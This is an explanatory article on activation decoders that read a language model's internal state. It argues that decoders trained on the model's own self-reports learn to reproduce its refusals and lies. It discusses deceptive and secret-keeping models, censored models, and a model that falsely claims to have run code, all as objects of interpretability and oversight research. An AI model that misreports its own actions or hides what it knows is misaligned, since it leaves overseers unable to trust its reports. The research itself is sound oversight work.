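# The circularity problem in activation decoders trained on a language model's own answers

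## How activation decoders are trained and who writes their answers

An activation decoder is a language model trained to answer questions about the internal state of another language model. A user gives it the numbers that the other model computed while processing some text, along with a question such as "What is the assistant's goal?", and it answers in plain English. Researchers also call these decoders activation verbalizers or activation oracles. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026; first version 2024) describes the training method that later decoders build on.

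Much of the interest in decoders comes from AI safety. A language model's statements about itself are a poor guide to what it has done, partly because developers generally do not train models to report their own misbehaviour, as *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) points out. A decoder might let researchers avoid relying on those statements, but training one requires example answers for it to imitate. Nobody can look up the right answers, and Pan and colleagues list this lack of ground truth among the limitations of their own method. If researchers take the answers from the model under study, the decoder may learn only to repeat what that model would say when asked. The circularity problem is that the decoder's training answers then come from the source it is supposed to improve on. How much this affects a particular decoder depends on who wrote its answers, which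 varies considerably between published training methods.

### Activations, subject model and decoder

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Its activations are the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. Pan and colleagues report their main results on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list. A mechanism called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activations at the end of a user's question can reflect an instruction given several sentences earlier.

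The subject model (called the "target model" in many papers) is the model whose activations researchers want to read. The decoder is a second model, usually a copy of the subject model with some extra training. Each training example contains activations, a question, and an answer that serves as the label.

Training labels can come from the subject's own answers, from its behaviour, or from what experimenters trained into it. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) tests decoders on subjects that hint at a secret word, such as "tree", without ever stating it. If such a subject were asked whether it is holding back a word, it might answer "no". A researcher who used that "no" as a training answer would be using a self-report label, meaning the subject's own reply to a question about itself or its context. A researcher who noticed the hints about trunks and leaves and wrote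 down "yes" would be using a behaviour label, which is based on what the subject goes on to do. The experimenters who trained the word into the subject already know the answer, so their label is known by construction. The example is also a conflict item, a test case on which the subject's direct answer differs from the independently known truth. Conflict items matter to the dispute because on all other cases a decoder that repeats the subject and one that reads something more will give the same answer.

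### Direct questioning and transcript reading

The obvious alternative to a decoder is direct questioning, which means asking the subject model the same question in plain text, with its context in place. This takes very little compute and doesn't require access to activations.

Some papers compare decoders with a model that reads the transcript, rather than with the subject's own answer to a follow-up question. The two comparisons are easy to confuse, but *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* separates them. In what it calls assistant follow-up, the subject gets the question as the next turn of the same conversation. In transcript monitoring, the researchers paste the finished conversation into a fresh prompt as text and ask about "the assistant" in the third person. The model reading it may be the same one or a different and more capable one. The setting can change the answer,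 because a model in mid-conversation may stick to what it has already claimed, while a model reading the pasted transcript has no earlier claims of its own to stay consistent with. In one example from the paper, the open model Qwen3.6-27B falsely claimed to have run some code and repeated the claim when the user asked about it.

Pan and colleagues compare their decoder with GPT-4 at naming the character that a hidden instruction told Llama to play. GPT-4 received the full dialogue, including Llama's replies, and had to pick from a list of characters. The result helps show how much an outside reader can infer from the transcript, but not what Llama would have said if asked directly who it was playing. Circularity calls for a comparison with Llama's direct answers, because a decoder trained on a model's self-reports learns to imitate such answers.

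### Latent Interpretation Tuning

Pan and colleagues call their training procedure Latent Interpretation Tuning. Most prompts would give a decoder little to describe. For example, a model asked "What color is the sky?" answers in its default style. The researchers therefore put an instruction, called the control, before the question, called the stimulus. With the control "Imagine you are a pirate", the model replies with something like "It be blue, matey". A suitable training question is then "How will the assistant speak?", with the label "Like a pirate".

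The subject processes the control and stimulus together, and the researchers record its activations at layer 15, near the middle of the model. They then run the decoder, which starts as an exact copy of the subject, on a row of dummy tokens followed by the question. At layer 0 of the decoder, they replace the dummy tokens' activations with the recorded ones. The decoder then computes as any language model does, with the recorded activations in place of those for ordinary words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token of the answer.

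Training lowers the cross-entropy between the decoder's predictions and the label. If the label consists of tokens a₁ to aₙ, the loss is

loss = − Σₜ log p(aₜ | activations, question, a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

The loss depends only on the probabilities the decoder gives to the label's words. It is large when those probabilities are low and would be zero if each were one. Training updates only a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the decoder, and does not change the subject. Because the loss does not measure whether the label is true of the subject, training pushes the decoder toward a false label as strongly as toward a true one.

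Pan and colleagues chose the layers by searching over five reading layers and five writing layers. Reading at layer 15 and writing at layer 0 gave the lowest test loss, 1.013. Reading at layer 0 instead raised it to 1.165, and writing at layer 30 raised it to 1.269. They find this sensible because middle layers hold the richest representation of meaning and inserting it early leaves the decoder the most layers to process it. Writing at layer 7 did almost as well (1.017), so the exact insertion point may not matter much.

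The activations recorded over the control, "Imagine you are a pirate", still contain a trace of those words, so a decoder could score well by picking up the word "pirate" and repeating it. To prevent this, the researchers sometimes mask the control, withholding its activations and supplying only those of the stimulus. The stimulus, "What color is the sky?", doesn't mention a pirate, but its activations carry information about one because attention brought it forward from the control. The dataset mixes examples with activations from the control alone, from the stimulus alone, and from the stimulus together with the reply. Pan and colleagues report that in early experiments, decoders trained on a naively built dataset often failed to generalise.

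### Who wrote the LatentQA answers

The finished dataset has 16,732 items. Of these, 8,703 give the model some information in its context and ask about it, 4,670 give it a goal, and 3,359 give it a persona.

OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview wrote the answers in the *LatentQA* dataset, although the dataset is about the subject, Llama. The researchers wrote a first list of controls by hand, and o1-preview generated several thousand more. It then expanded each control into a dialogue and wrote questions and answers about that dialogue. It also wrote the assistant's replies in the dialogues, because it followed the controls more faithfully than Llama did. Llama only processed the finished conversations to produce the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), also reports that an outside proprietary model generated both the control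 prompts and the question-answer pairs. The conference abstract of *LatentQA* may lead some readers to think the subject wrote the answers, because it uses the phrase "pseudo-labeled dataset". Machine-learning researchers use that term for labels that a model produced, and the abstract doesn't specify which model.

The subject model did not generate the labels in the original LatentQA data, so circularity in the strict sense does not arise there. The weakness of these data is that some answers go beyond what the control says. If the prompt tells the model to be a pirate, an answer that restates this is almost certain to be correct. But other answers add what the control seems to imply. In an illustration from the paper, the question "What is the model's goal?" has the answer "To sail the Seven Seas", although the control mentioned no such goal. That answer reflects o1-preview's idea of a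 pirate, and it is unknown whether Llama represented any such goal. The procedure as Pan and colleagues describe it has no step that checks such answers against Llama's behaviour. A decoder trained this way could learn o1-preview's stereotypes along with the meaning of the activations.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) consider the dataset low quality because its questions are about details of a prompt rather than the model's own reasoning, and because the answers are often hard to retrieve from the activations. A decoder that has to produce an answer it cannot find learns to guess, which may be one source of the vague and invented answers that users complain about.

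### The Activation Oracle mixture

Karvonen and colleagues kept the LatentQA questions and added much more data around them. Their decoders, the Activation Oracles, train on about one million examples, or 65 million tokens:

- 600,000 items ask the decoder to predict the tokens just before or just after the stretch of text from which the activations came. Half of the text is web pages and half is chat conversations from public collections.
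- 336,000 items are yes/no questions, such as "Is this sentiment positive?", built from seven existing classification datasets. They cover, among other things, true and false statements, the tense of verbs, and whether one sentence follows from another.
- 64,000 items are questions about system prompts from the LatentQA data. The number exceeds 16,732 presumably because each dialogue comes with several question-answer pairs.

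The share of answers written by o1-preview thus falls to 6.4%. Another 60% come from the text itself and the rest from the answer keys of existing datasets, so the subject again supplies none. Karvonen and colleagues mention "on-policy" data, meaning text that the subject generated, only as a possible improvement for later work.

The mechanics differ a little from Latent Interpretation Tuning. The activations come from three depths of the subject, at 25%, 50% and 75% of its layers, and the question states which layer they are from. The researchers also add the recorded vector to the decoder's own activation where Pan and colleagues' method replaces it. If h is the decoder's activation at a placeholder token after its second layer and v is the recorded vector, the new activation is

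h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as the activation already there. Replacing that activation had caused trouble because the activations at the placeholder positions grew during training, 20-fold when the researchers inserted at the first layer and 100,000-fold when they inserted at the second.

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) trained a series of oracles for Qwen3-8B and for versions of it fine-tuned to keep a secret word. The training data were identical throughout, and only the model that supplied the activations changed. The same data could be reused because the answers in them did not depend on the subject model. With self-report labels, researchers would have to collect all the answers again for each new subject, because it would give new replies.

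Taking answers from the text has its own drawback, known as text inversion, in which a decoder recovers the input text from the activations and then reasons from that text alone, as any outside reader could. Predicting nearby tokens, which makes up most of the training mixture, may encourage this because it requires recovering the surrounding text. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports a possible example. An oracle had some success at explaining why a reasoning model backtracks, but a follow-up experiment with edited text suggested that its correct answers mostly restated keywords near where the activations were read. To limit this risk, Karvonen and colleagues supply the activation of only a single token in two thirds of the classification items, because a longer sequence would let the decoder solve many of the tasks by reconstructing the sentence.

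### Decoders that learn from the subject's own words

Some recipes use text that the subject writes. Bauer and colleagues replaced the LatentQA questions with new ones built from the subject's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits each chain of thought in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. The decoder then receives activations from the first part only. This change raised the average score on their own test suite from 0.244 to 0.310, where zero is chance level. It was the largest single gain in a recipe that reached 0.435 overall. Separately, replacing the web text in the token-prediction task with text that the subject had generated raised the score from 0.244 to 0.274.

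Here the content of the label does depend on the subject. An outside model chooses the question and words the answer, but it works from the subject's written reasoning. If that reasoning omits what actually drove a decision, the label will normally omit it too.

In August 2026, Choi and colleagues published an oracle for Qwen3.6-27B that is probably the nearest thing to a decoder trained on the subject's replies. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* reports that the oracle was trained to predict the subject's behaviour and to reconstruct the input text. Even predicting behaviour does not quite supply self-report labels, because the subject's reply is by definition the correct answer to "What will the model reply?", even if the reply is false. A reply becomes a self-report label when it is used as the answer to a question about something else, as when the subject's "no" is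 used as the answer to "Is the model hiding a word?".

Cases of that pure kind are rare in the published literature. LatentQA, the Activation Oracles and the recipe of Bauer and colleagues don't use them. The sharpest form of the circularity problem therefore applies mostly to a design that researchers might be tempted to use, because the subject's replies are easy to generate in unlimited number, and less to the decoders they have released.

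*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* also takes its labels from the subject model's behavior. It samples five of the subject's responses to the same prompt and has Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, write questions and answers about what the responses have in common. It uses these to train an "observer", which is the subject itself answering in a separate role. The observer is therefore not a decoder, but the same labels would work for training one.

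### Sources of labels compared

The table orders the sources by how far the answer depends on what the subject says. Measured interventions and reconstruction are at the bottom because they depend on this least, although both depend heavily on what the subject computes. In an intervention, researchers change an activation and record what happens to the output. Karvonen and colleagues cite earlier work that trained models to explain such effects. Natural language autoencoders use reconstruction. They turn an activation into text, which is scored by how well a second model can rebuild the activation from it. A decoder can also be trained on more than one source. Bauer and colleagues note that the original natural language autoencoders were finally trained on the LatentQA questions, and therefore on answers written by o1-preview.

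| Source of the label | Who or what fixes the answer | What the answer takes from the subject | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reports | The subject, replying to a question about itself or its context | Everything | Rare in pure form; the oracle of Choi and colleagues probably comes nearest |
| Reasoning text | An outside model that works from the subject's chain of thought | The content, though not the wording | Bauer and colleagues |
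| Behaviour as judged by another model | An outside model that compares sampled responses | What it does, apart from any account it gives of itself | The observer in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* |
| Description of the prompt | An outside model that wrote or read the prompt | Nothing | Pan and colleagues |
| The text itself | The neighbouring tokens, or the answer key of an existing dataset | Nothing, unless the subject generated the text | Karvonen and colleagues |
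| Facts known by construction | The experimenters, who put the fact into the prompt or the weights | Nothing, though the fact must have taken hold in the subject | A secret word trained into the subject |
| Measured effects of interventions | A measurement of how the output changes | Its output, as the thing measured | Explaining what happens after a swap of activations |
| Reconstruction | No written answer; the error in rebuilding the activation is the score | The activation itself | Natural language autoencoders |

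## The case that a decoder can only repeat its labels

Suppose all of a decoder's training answers come from the subject model's own replies. A critic can argue that no amount of training will then make the decoder more informative than the subject, because the training loss is lowest when the decoder predicts exactly what the subject would have said. If anything, this argument applies better to a strong decoder with plenty of data than to a weak one with little.

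### The optimum of the training loss

Let x be a context, such as a conversation, and h the subject's activations on it. Let q be a question, s the subject's direct answer to q when given x, and t the true answer about the subject. In the secret-word example, q might be "Is the model holding back a word?", with s = "no" and t = "yes".

If p(s | h, q) is the probability that the decoder gives to the whole answer s, the cross-entropy loss is −log p(s | h, q). Its average over the training distribution splits into two parts:

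E[−log p(s | h, q)] = H(s | h, q) + E[KL(P(· | h, q) ‖ p(· | h, q))]

P(s | h, q) is the actual frequency with which the subject gives the answer s when the activations are h and the question is q. H is the entropy of the subject's answers, or how unpredictable they remain given h and q, and the decoder can't change it. The KL term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the decoder's probabilities p(s | h, q) are from the actual frequencies. It is never negative and is zero only when the two match, so the loss is lowest when p(s | h, q) = P(s | h, q).

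This is a standard result in the statistics of forecasting. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a scoring rule strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the probabilities she believes. The logarithmic score, or cross-entropy loss, has this property. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) gives the version that applies to decoders, where the forecaster sees an input first and gets the best expected score only by stating the distribution of the outcome given that input.

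Statisticians often recommend such scores because they encourage honest forecasts, but they encourage honesty only about the outcome used for scoring. If an employer scored a weather forecaster against the newspaper's account of the rain, the forecaster would do best by predicting the newspaper's account. Similarly, a decoder trained on self-report labels does best by predicting those labels, because t does not appear in the formula.

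The same mathematics applies to every kind of label, so a decoder at the optimum always repeats its labels. It perfectly predicts what o1-preview would have written if it was trained on the original LatentQA data, or the facts if it was trained on facts known by construction. Repeating the labels is a problem only to the extent that they are wrong.

A user would learn at least as much by asking the subject a question a few times as by using a decoder trained on its self-reports, and asking would take less compute. The subject computes h from x, so h cannot contain anything about the context that x lacks. If h keeps everything that affects the answer, P(s | h, q) equals P(s | x, q), the distribution from which the subject samples its own replies. If h loses some of that information, the decoder's predictions are less sharp.

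### A worked example with 1,000 contexts

Some models' failures do depend on the topic. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied open models from Chinese developers. These models often refuse, deflect or state falsehoods when asked about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs. They sometimes answer correctly, which the researchers take as evidence that the models have the knowledge and were trained to suppress it.

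A simplified example with invented numbers shows what a decoder would learn from such a subject. There are 1,000 contexts, each containing one statement, and q is "Does the model treat this statement as true?" The correct answer, t, is whether the subject's activations represent the statement as true or as false. On each topic, they represent half the statements as true and half as false. When researchers ask the subject directly, it reports t correctly in 700 contexts, refuses to answer in 200 and gives the opposite answer in 100. The topic triggers the failures. The subject always refuses on one topic, always gives the opposite answer on another and is always correct on the rest. The topic is also easy to read from h.

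So the subject has only one possible reply for any given h. The ideal decoder gives that reply a probability of one, and therefore reproduces all 300 failures.

| Contexts | Subject's direct answer | Decoder at the optimum | Decoder that always answers truthfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 on ordinary topics | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 200 on the refused topic | Refusal | Refusal | Correct |
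| 100 on the misreported topic | False | False | Correct |
| Agreement with s | 1,000 | 1,000 | 700 |
| Agreement with t | 700 | 700 | 1,000 |

Training would strongly favour the imitating decoder. Suppose each decoder assigns a probability of 0.98 to its top answer and 0.01 to each of the other two. The imitating decoder then has a loss of −ln 0.98, or about 0.02, on every context. The truthful decoder has the same loss on the 700 ordinary contexts but a loss of −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, on the other 300, for an average of 1.40. Even if researchers started with the truthful decoder, further training on these labels would teach it to refuse and misreport.

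Training also gives the decoder a reason to detect the trigger. Without using the topic, a decoder that could read t perfectly would do best to assign 0.7 to the correct answer, 0.2 to a refusal and 0.1 to the false answer, for an average loss of about 0.80. Using the topic brings the loss down to zero. (Failures that occurred at random, with no trace in h, would give the decoder nothing of this kind to learn.)

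Real subjects are less consistent than this one. If the subject gave the true answer on a censored topic in one try out of ten, the ideal decoder would give the true answer a probability of 10%. A researcher would then get the true answer about as often by sampling the decoder as by asking the subject.

### Circular evaluation

A decoder with this fault could pass its tests. Researchers normally score a decoder on examples kept out of training. If the answers to those examples are also the subject's replies, the imitating decoder scores 1,000 out of 1,000 and the truthful one scores 700, so the researchers would keep the imitator. Testing on new topics would not help as long as the subject still supplied the answers. A full score would show only that the decoder had learned to predict the subject's replies.

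Even an independent answer key helps distinguish the two decoders only if the test contains enough conflict items. With 300 in 1,000, their scores differ by 30 percentage points. With three in 1,000, the difference would be 0.3 points, which is too small to tell apart from noise.

Published evaluations have moved away from the training data. Karvonen and colleagues note that researchers had tested earlier, narrowly trained decoders narrowly, for instance on user attributes held out from the training set. They object that such tests don't show whether a decoder generalises. A test set built in the same way as the training set will also normally have the same errors in its answers, so tests on very different tasks help with circularity too, provided that their answers come from a different source than the training answers.

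Conflict items also need careful scoring. Bauer and colleagues found that decoders based on Qwen models tend to answer "No" to yes/no questions regardless of the question. On a test of whether a model was being sycophantic, the original Activation Oracle scored 0.50 when judged by its final answers and 0.83 when judged by the relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No", with chance at 0.5 on both measures. In many conflict items the subject's false answer is a denial, so a decoder biased toward "No" would seem to be imitating the subject even if its probabilities contained a good deal of information about the truth.

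### Eliciting latent knowledge

The worry is older than activation decoders. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system predicts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. Some actions would let a thief replace the diamond with a fake that looks real on camera. The predictor must represent the swap internally to predict the image, but a person watching the video would not notice it.

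The proposed remedy is to train a "reporter", an extra component that answers questions from the predictor's internal state. Humans supply the training answers, but only for scenarios simple enough that they are confident of what happened. Christiano and his co-authors describe two reporters that would fit these answers equally well. The "direct translator" converts what the predictor represents into human terms. The "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the video. When the thief leaves a fake, the direct translator reports a theft and the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. Researchers still use both terms, for example in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026).

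An activation decoder is a kind of reporter. With self-report labels, the subject replaces the human labeller, and a decoder that predicts the subject's reply replaces the human simulator. The labellers go wrong for different reasons. The humans in the vault story can't see the swap, while the subject in the worked example has the right answer in its activations but doesn't give it. The training loss doesn't depend on why a label is wrong.

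If the labels contain systematic errors, the simulator copies them and gets a lower loss than the translator. Christiano and colleagues roughly estimate that if a learner needs 10,000 examples to arrive at the direct translator, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 should be safe. The worked example has 3,000 bad labels in 10,000. Christiano and colleagues are fairly optimistic about reducing errors, and suggest rechecking surprising labels and penalising only answers that a human is confident are wrong. Both remedies require someone who can recognise a wrong label, and it's often unclear who could do that for a question about a model's internal state.

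Even if researchers could identify and delete the 300 bad labels, the remaining data would not favour the translator over the simulator, because both give the same answers on the other 700 contexts and have the same loss. The outcome would then depend on inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. Christiano and colleagues regard this as the more fundamental difficulty and write that it is "not obvious which one gradient descent would find".

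There is some reason to expect a decoder to end up as a simulator, because it usually starts as a copy of the subject and so already has the machinery that turns activations into the subject's replies. Christiano and colleagues discuss a similar shortcut, in which the reporter reuses the predictor's existing model of human behaviour, although they think training could favour the simulator even without it. A small experiment suggests that the starting point matters. The post *activation oracles significantly underperform without a safe…* describes two decoders trained from copies of a small language model, OLMo-2-1b, that already had quirks. One copy preferred Italian food and the other was fixated on military submarines. The decoders rarely identified the quirk they had started with. This is evidence about inherited weights, not labels, but a decoder trained on self-reports would typically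 have both problems.

Better training data would help up to a point. One proposal in the 2021 report is to have a person tamper with the vault and then write the labels, since that person knows what happened even when observers don't. This rules out a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates a very thorough observer who checks for every trick a human could think of. Giving the labellers AI assistants would let them label cases they otherwise couldn't, but a reporter could simulate assisted humans too, and would still fail wherever the predictor's knowledge went beyond theirs.

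Penalizing simulation has similar difficulties. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a later review of proposed solutions, considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. Its counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a random seed to choose among the situations a human would consider possible. The reporter's answers would vary as required without conveying what the predictor represents.

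These arguments consider the worst case. Christiano and colleagues reject a proposal as soon as they can describe a plausible situation in which it would fail, however unlikely that situation is. The arguments therefore show that training data may fail to select the translator, but not how often this happens in practice. Decoder researchers also have an easier problem in one respect, because they can train on labels known by construction, and a decoder that simulates the subject will get the conflict items among them wrong.

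### Limits of the argument

The theorem that Waghmare and Ziegel state determines the best forecast only for inputs that occur in the training distribution. In the worked example, researchers would probably discard the 200 refusals, because a refusal is a useless training answer. The decoder would then train on the other 800 contexts, and the theorem would not determine its answers on the refused topic. It might read t correctly there, as it does in the 700 ordinary contexts, or it might give the opposite answer, as it does in the 100 misreported ones.

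The result also describes the optimum, which real training only approaches. Researchers train a small adapter on a limited number of examples and stop after a fixed number of steps. They may stop after the decoder has learned to read t but before it has learned the exceptions.

However, a decoder that falls short of the optimum is not necessarily truthful. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* shows this in a secret-word experiment. In the setting with the clearest effect, an oracle trained on activations from the unmodified model named the subject's word in 94% of cases. Oracles trained on a subject with a different secret word did so in 71% of cases, and those trained on a subject with the same secret word in only 35%. A simple classifier could still recover the word from the activations inside the failing oracles. Switching off the oracle's extra training in layers 18 to 23 raised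 the probability of the right word the most. None of the labels were self-reports, so the experiment does not test circular labels. It still makes the argument's conclusion more believable, because these decoders had the answer available internally and failed to give it.

It is tempting to support the argument with the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory under which processing a signal cannot add information to it. If d is the decoder's answer, computed from h, then

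I(t; d) ≤ I(t; h)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. But this limits the decoder only by what h contains. In the worked example, t is a yes/no fact with even odds, which amounts to one bit, and h contains all of it. The subject's direct answers reveal only about 0.37 bits about t, because some are refusals and some are false. The inequality would hold the decoder to 0.37 bits if it computed its answers from s, but it computes them from h, and s affects only its training. The ideal decoder does end up at 0.37 bits, but only because imitating s minimises the loss. With correct labels, the same decoder could extract the full bit from the same activations.

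## The case that a decoder can exceed its labels

Models trained to imitate a source sometimes outperform it. If a decoder trained on self-report labels could do the same, the subject's answers would not limit it. The decoder might do this by averaging out the subject's random errors, applying what it learned from honest answers to contexts where the subject refuses or lies, losing the subject's tendency to refuse, or using information in the activations that the subject leaves out of its replies.

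### Weak-to-strong generalisation

The best-known precedent comes from OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for humans supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained larger models on those labels. They measured the result as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

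PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the score of the same large model trained on correct answers. A student that only matches its supervisor has a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap. It recovered only about 10% when the task was to predict which chatbot responses people prefer.

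This is compatible with the theorem that the loss is lowest at P(s | h, q). Burns and colleagues expect a PGR of zero with unlimited data, because the student would then copy its supervisor perfectly. In their experiments, students with much weaker supervisors often improved at first and then got worse before finishing one pass through the data. Stopping each student when it performed best would have raised the PGR on language tasks by 15 percentage points, but finding that point requires correct answers. They also added a loss term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when those predictions contradicted the label. For the largest student and smallest supervisor, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

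Burns and colleagues suggest that the strong student already represents the task well, so the labels only have to elicit what it knows. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a version of this claim for small two-layer networks. A decoder is usually a copy of the subject, so it is no more capable than the model that produced its labels. To exceed those labels, it would have to report what the subject represents even where that differs from the subject's answers.

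### Averaging out random errors

Suppose instead that the subject's failures in the same 1,000 contexts have no pattern. Each answer is correct with probability 0.7, independently of h, and is otherwise the opposite of the truth. The ideal decoder matches these frequencies, so it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.7 in every context. Sampling from the decoder gives about 700 right answers, the same as asking the subject once per context, but always taking the decoder's most likely answer gives all 1,000.

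Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove a more general result in *Transcendence*. A model that perfectly imitates a group of experts can't beat the best of them if users sample from it directly, but it can if they sample at a low temperature, which makes the model favour its most likely outputs. This works even with a single expert, provided that the expert's mistakes are random. The researchers also trained small models on records of online chess games. Models trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000 or up to 1,300 played at about 1,500 when the temperature was close to zero. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, which the researchers attribute to less diverse data.

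The gain can be large when there are many experts. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, simulated experts who each knew only 20% of a set of invented facts and made independent errors about the rest. A model trained on the writing of 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly. But a decoder trained on self-reports learns from only one expert, the subject model, so it can average out only the randomness in that model's replies.

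A user can usually get the same gain without a decoder by asking the subject the same question repeatedly and taking the majority answer. In the example, the majority of 11 answers is right about 92% of the time, and the majority of 51 is right more than 99% of the time. The decoder only saves the user from repeating the question.

One exception is when a subject gives the same wrong answer every time it sees a particular context, but its errors follow no pattern across contexts that a decoder could easily learn. Voting would not correct such errors, but a decoder might average them out by learning from many contexts. Burns and colleagues tested something similar by flipping labels at random, and students trained on these labels were substantially more accurate than the labels. With enough data and capacity, a decoder could in principle memorise such errors, so this gain also depends on stopping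 short of the optimum.

Averaging works only if the truth is the subject's most common answer. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves that when errors never change which label is most common, the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the true ones. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when errors do change the most common label in some fraction ε of cases. For a yes/no question, no method that uses only the noisy labels can then guarantee an extra error rate below ε/2, the rate that guessing in those cases would give. Taking the most likely answer can even do harm in those cases. If the subject gives the true answer about a censored topic one time in ten, taking its most likely answer hides the truth from a user who would sometimes have seen it by sampling.

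### Training on honest answers only

Suppose instead that the failures depend on the topic, as in the original example, and that researchers train the decoder only on the 700 contexts that the subject answered correctly, so every label is true. If the decoder learns to read whether the activations represent a statement as true, and continues to do so on the refused and misreported topics, it gets all 1,000 contexts right. A majority vote over the subject's answers can't match this, because the subject gets only 700 right however many times researchers ask it.

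For this to work, the activations must still represent the truth when the subject refuses or misreports, and in the same form as on ordinary topics. The decoder must also have learned to read that representation rather than the answer the subject is about to give. Training doesn't ensure this, because the two agree in all 700 training contexts.

Researchers would also have to find the 700 contexts. Refusals are easy to recognise, but false answers often look like true ones. Removing only the refusals would leave 800 labels, 100 of them false. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses a weak teacher's internal representations to choose which of its labels to trust. A similar filter could use the subject's activations, but researchers would have to train or check it on answers of known accuracy.

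*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives some idea of when labels on some examples help a classifier with others. Its guarantee covers a student whose teacher labels some examples wrongly and leaves others unlabelled. It requires those examples to have many correctly labelled neighbours, and the student to usually give neighbouring examples the same answer. A student that got many of those examples wrong would then also get many correctly labelled ones wrong, which the training loss would penalise.

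Scattered refusals would probably meet this condition, but a whole censored topic might not, because the subject model will also refuse most paraphrases of a refused question. It would help if the decoder represented true statements close together regardless of topic, but that is again an assumption about the activations.

### Probes on quirky models

The nearest controlled test of such transfer uses probes, small classifiers that read one fact from a model's activations. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight open models separately on each of 12 datasets, giving 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" appeared. In the addition dataset, for instance, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum if its first digit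 is one too high.

The researchers trained linear probes on activations from Alice's contexts and applied them in Bob's. The model is meant to answer correctly in Alice's contexts, so the training labels match both the right answer and the model's upcoming output. A decoder trained on the 700 honest contexts would face the same ambiguity.

The researchers scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts. In a harder test, they trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best type scored 0.79, which recovered about 75% of the gap between the 0.53 scored by probes trained on Bob's wrong answers and the 0.87 scored by probes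 trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts.

Probes trained with correct labels on Bob's contexts scored about 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice's, so the activations in Bob's contexts had lost almost no information about the correct answer. The choice of layer mattered more. Probes on middle layers usually matched the correct answer, while those on later layers sometimes matched the model's output.

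*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes a game in which the prompt states a secret bit (0 or 1), and the model should report it correctly to an ally and give the opposite to a rival. One version of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, learned through rewards to lie to rivals every time. A probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 with rivals at the final layer, so it almost perfectly tracked the answer the game called for instead of the truth. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000. This second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the correct labels for lies may not explain the whole difference.

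Testing on honest contexts would not have revealed the problem. In one condition with Llama-3.1-8B, two probes were perfectly accurate with allies, but one scored 0.080 with rivals and the other 0.986. As in the quirky models, results depended on the layer. Probes trained only on allies could score 1.000 at earlier layers even when they failed at the final layer. However, the prompt contains the bit, so these probes may have read a retained copy of the input, a simple form of text inversion.

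Transfer also depends on the kind of lie. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on one of five types of truth generalised to the others, but did poorly on two kinds of dishonesty. These were sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, and responses to prompts that told the model to play a dishonest person, where a true statement goes against the instruction. A probe trained on all the types together did well on all of them. This suggests that researchers need labelled examples of the kinds of dishonesty they want to detect, and filtering for honest answers would remove those examples.

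### Losing the habit of refusing

Some of a subject's failures may come from how it has learned to answer rather than from missing knowledge. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes models trained to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they know it when asked directly. A decoder that starts as a copy of such a subject and then trains on many plain answers might stop denying the fact while retaining the knowledge.

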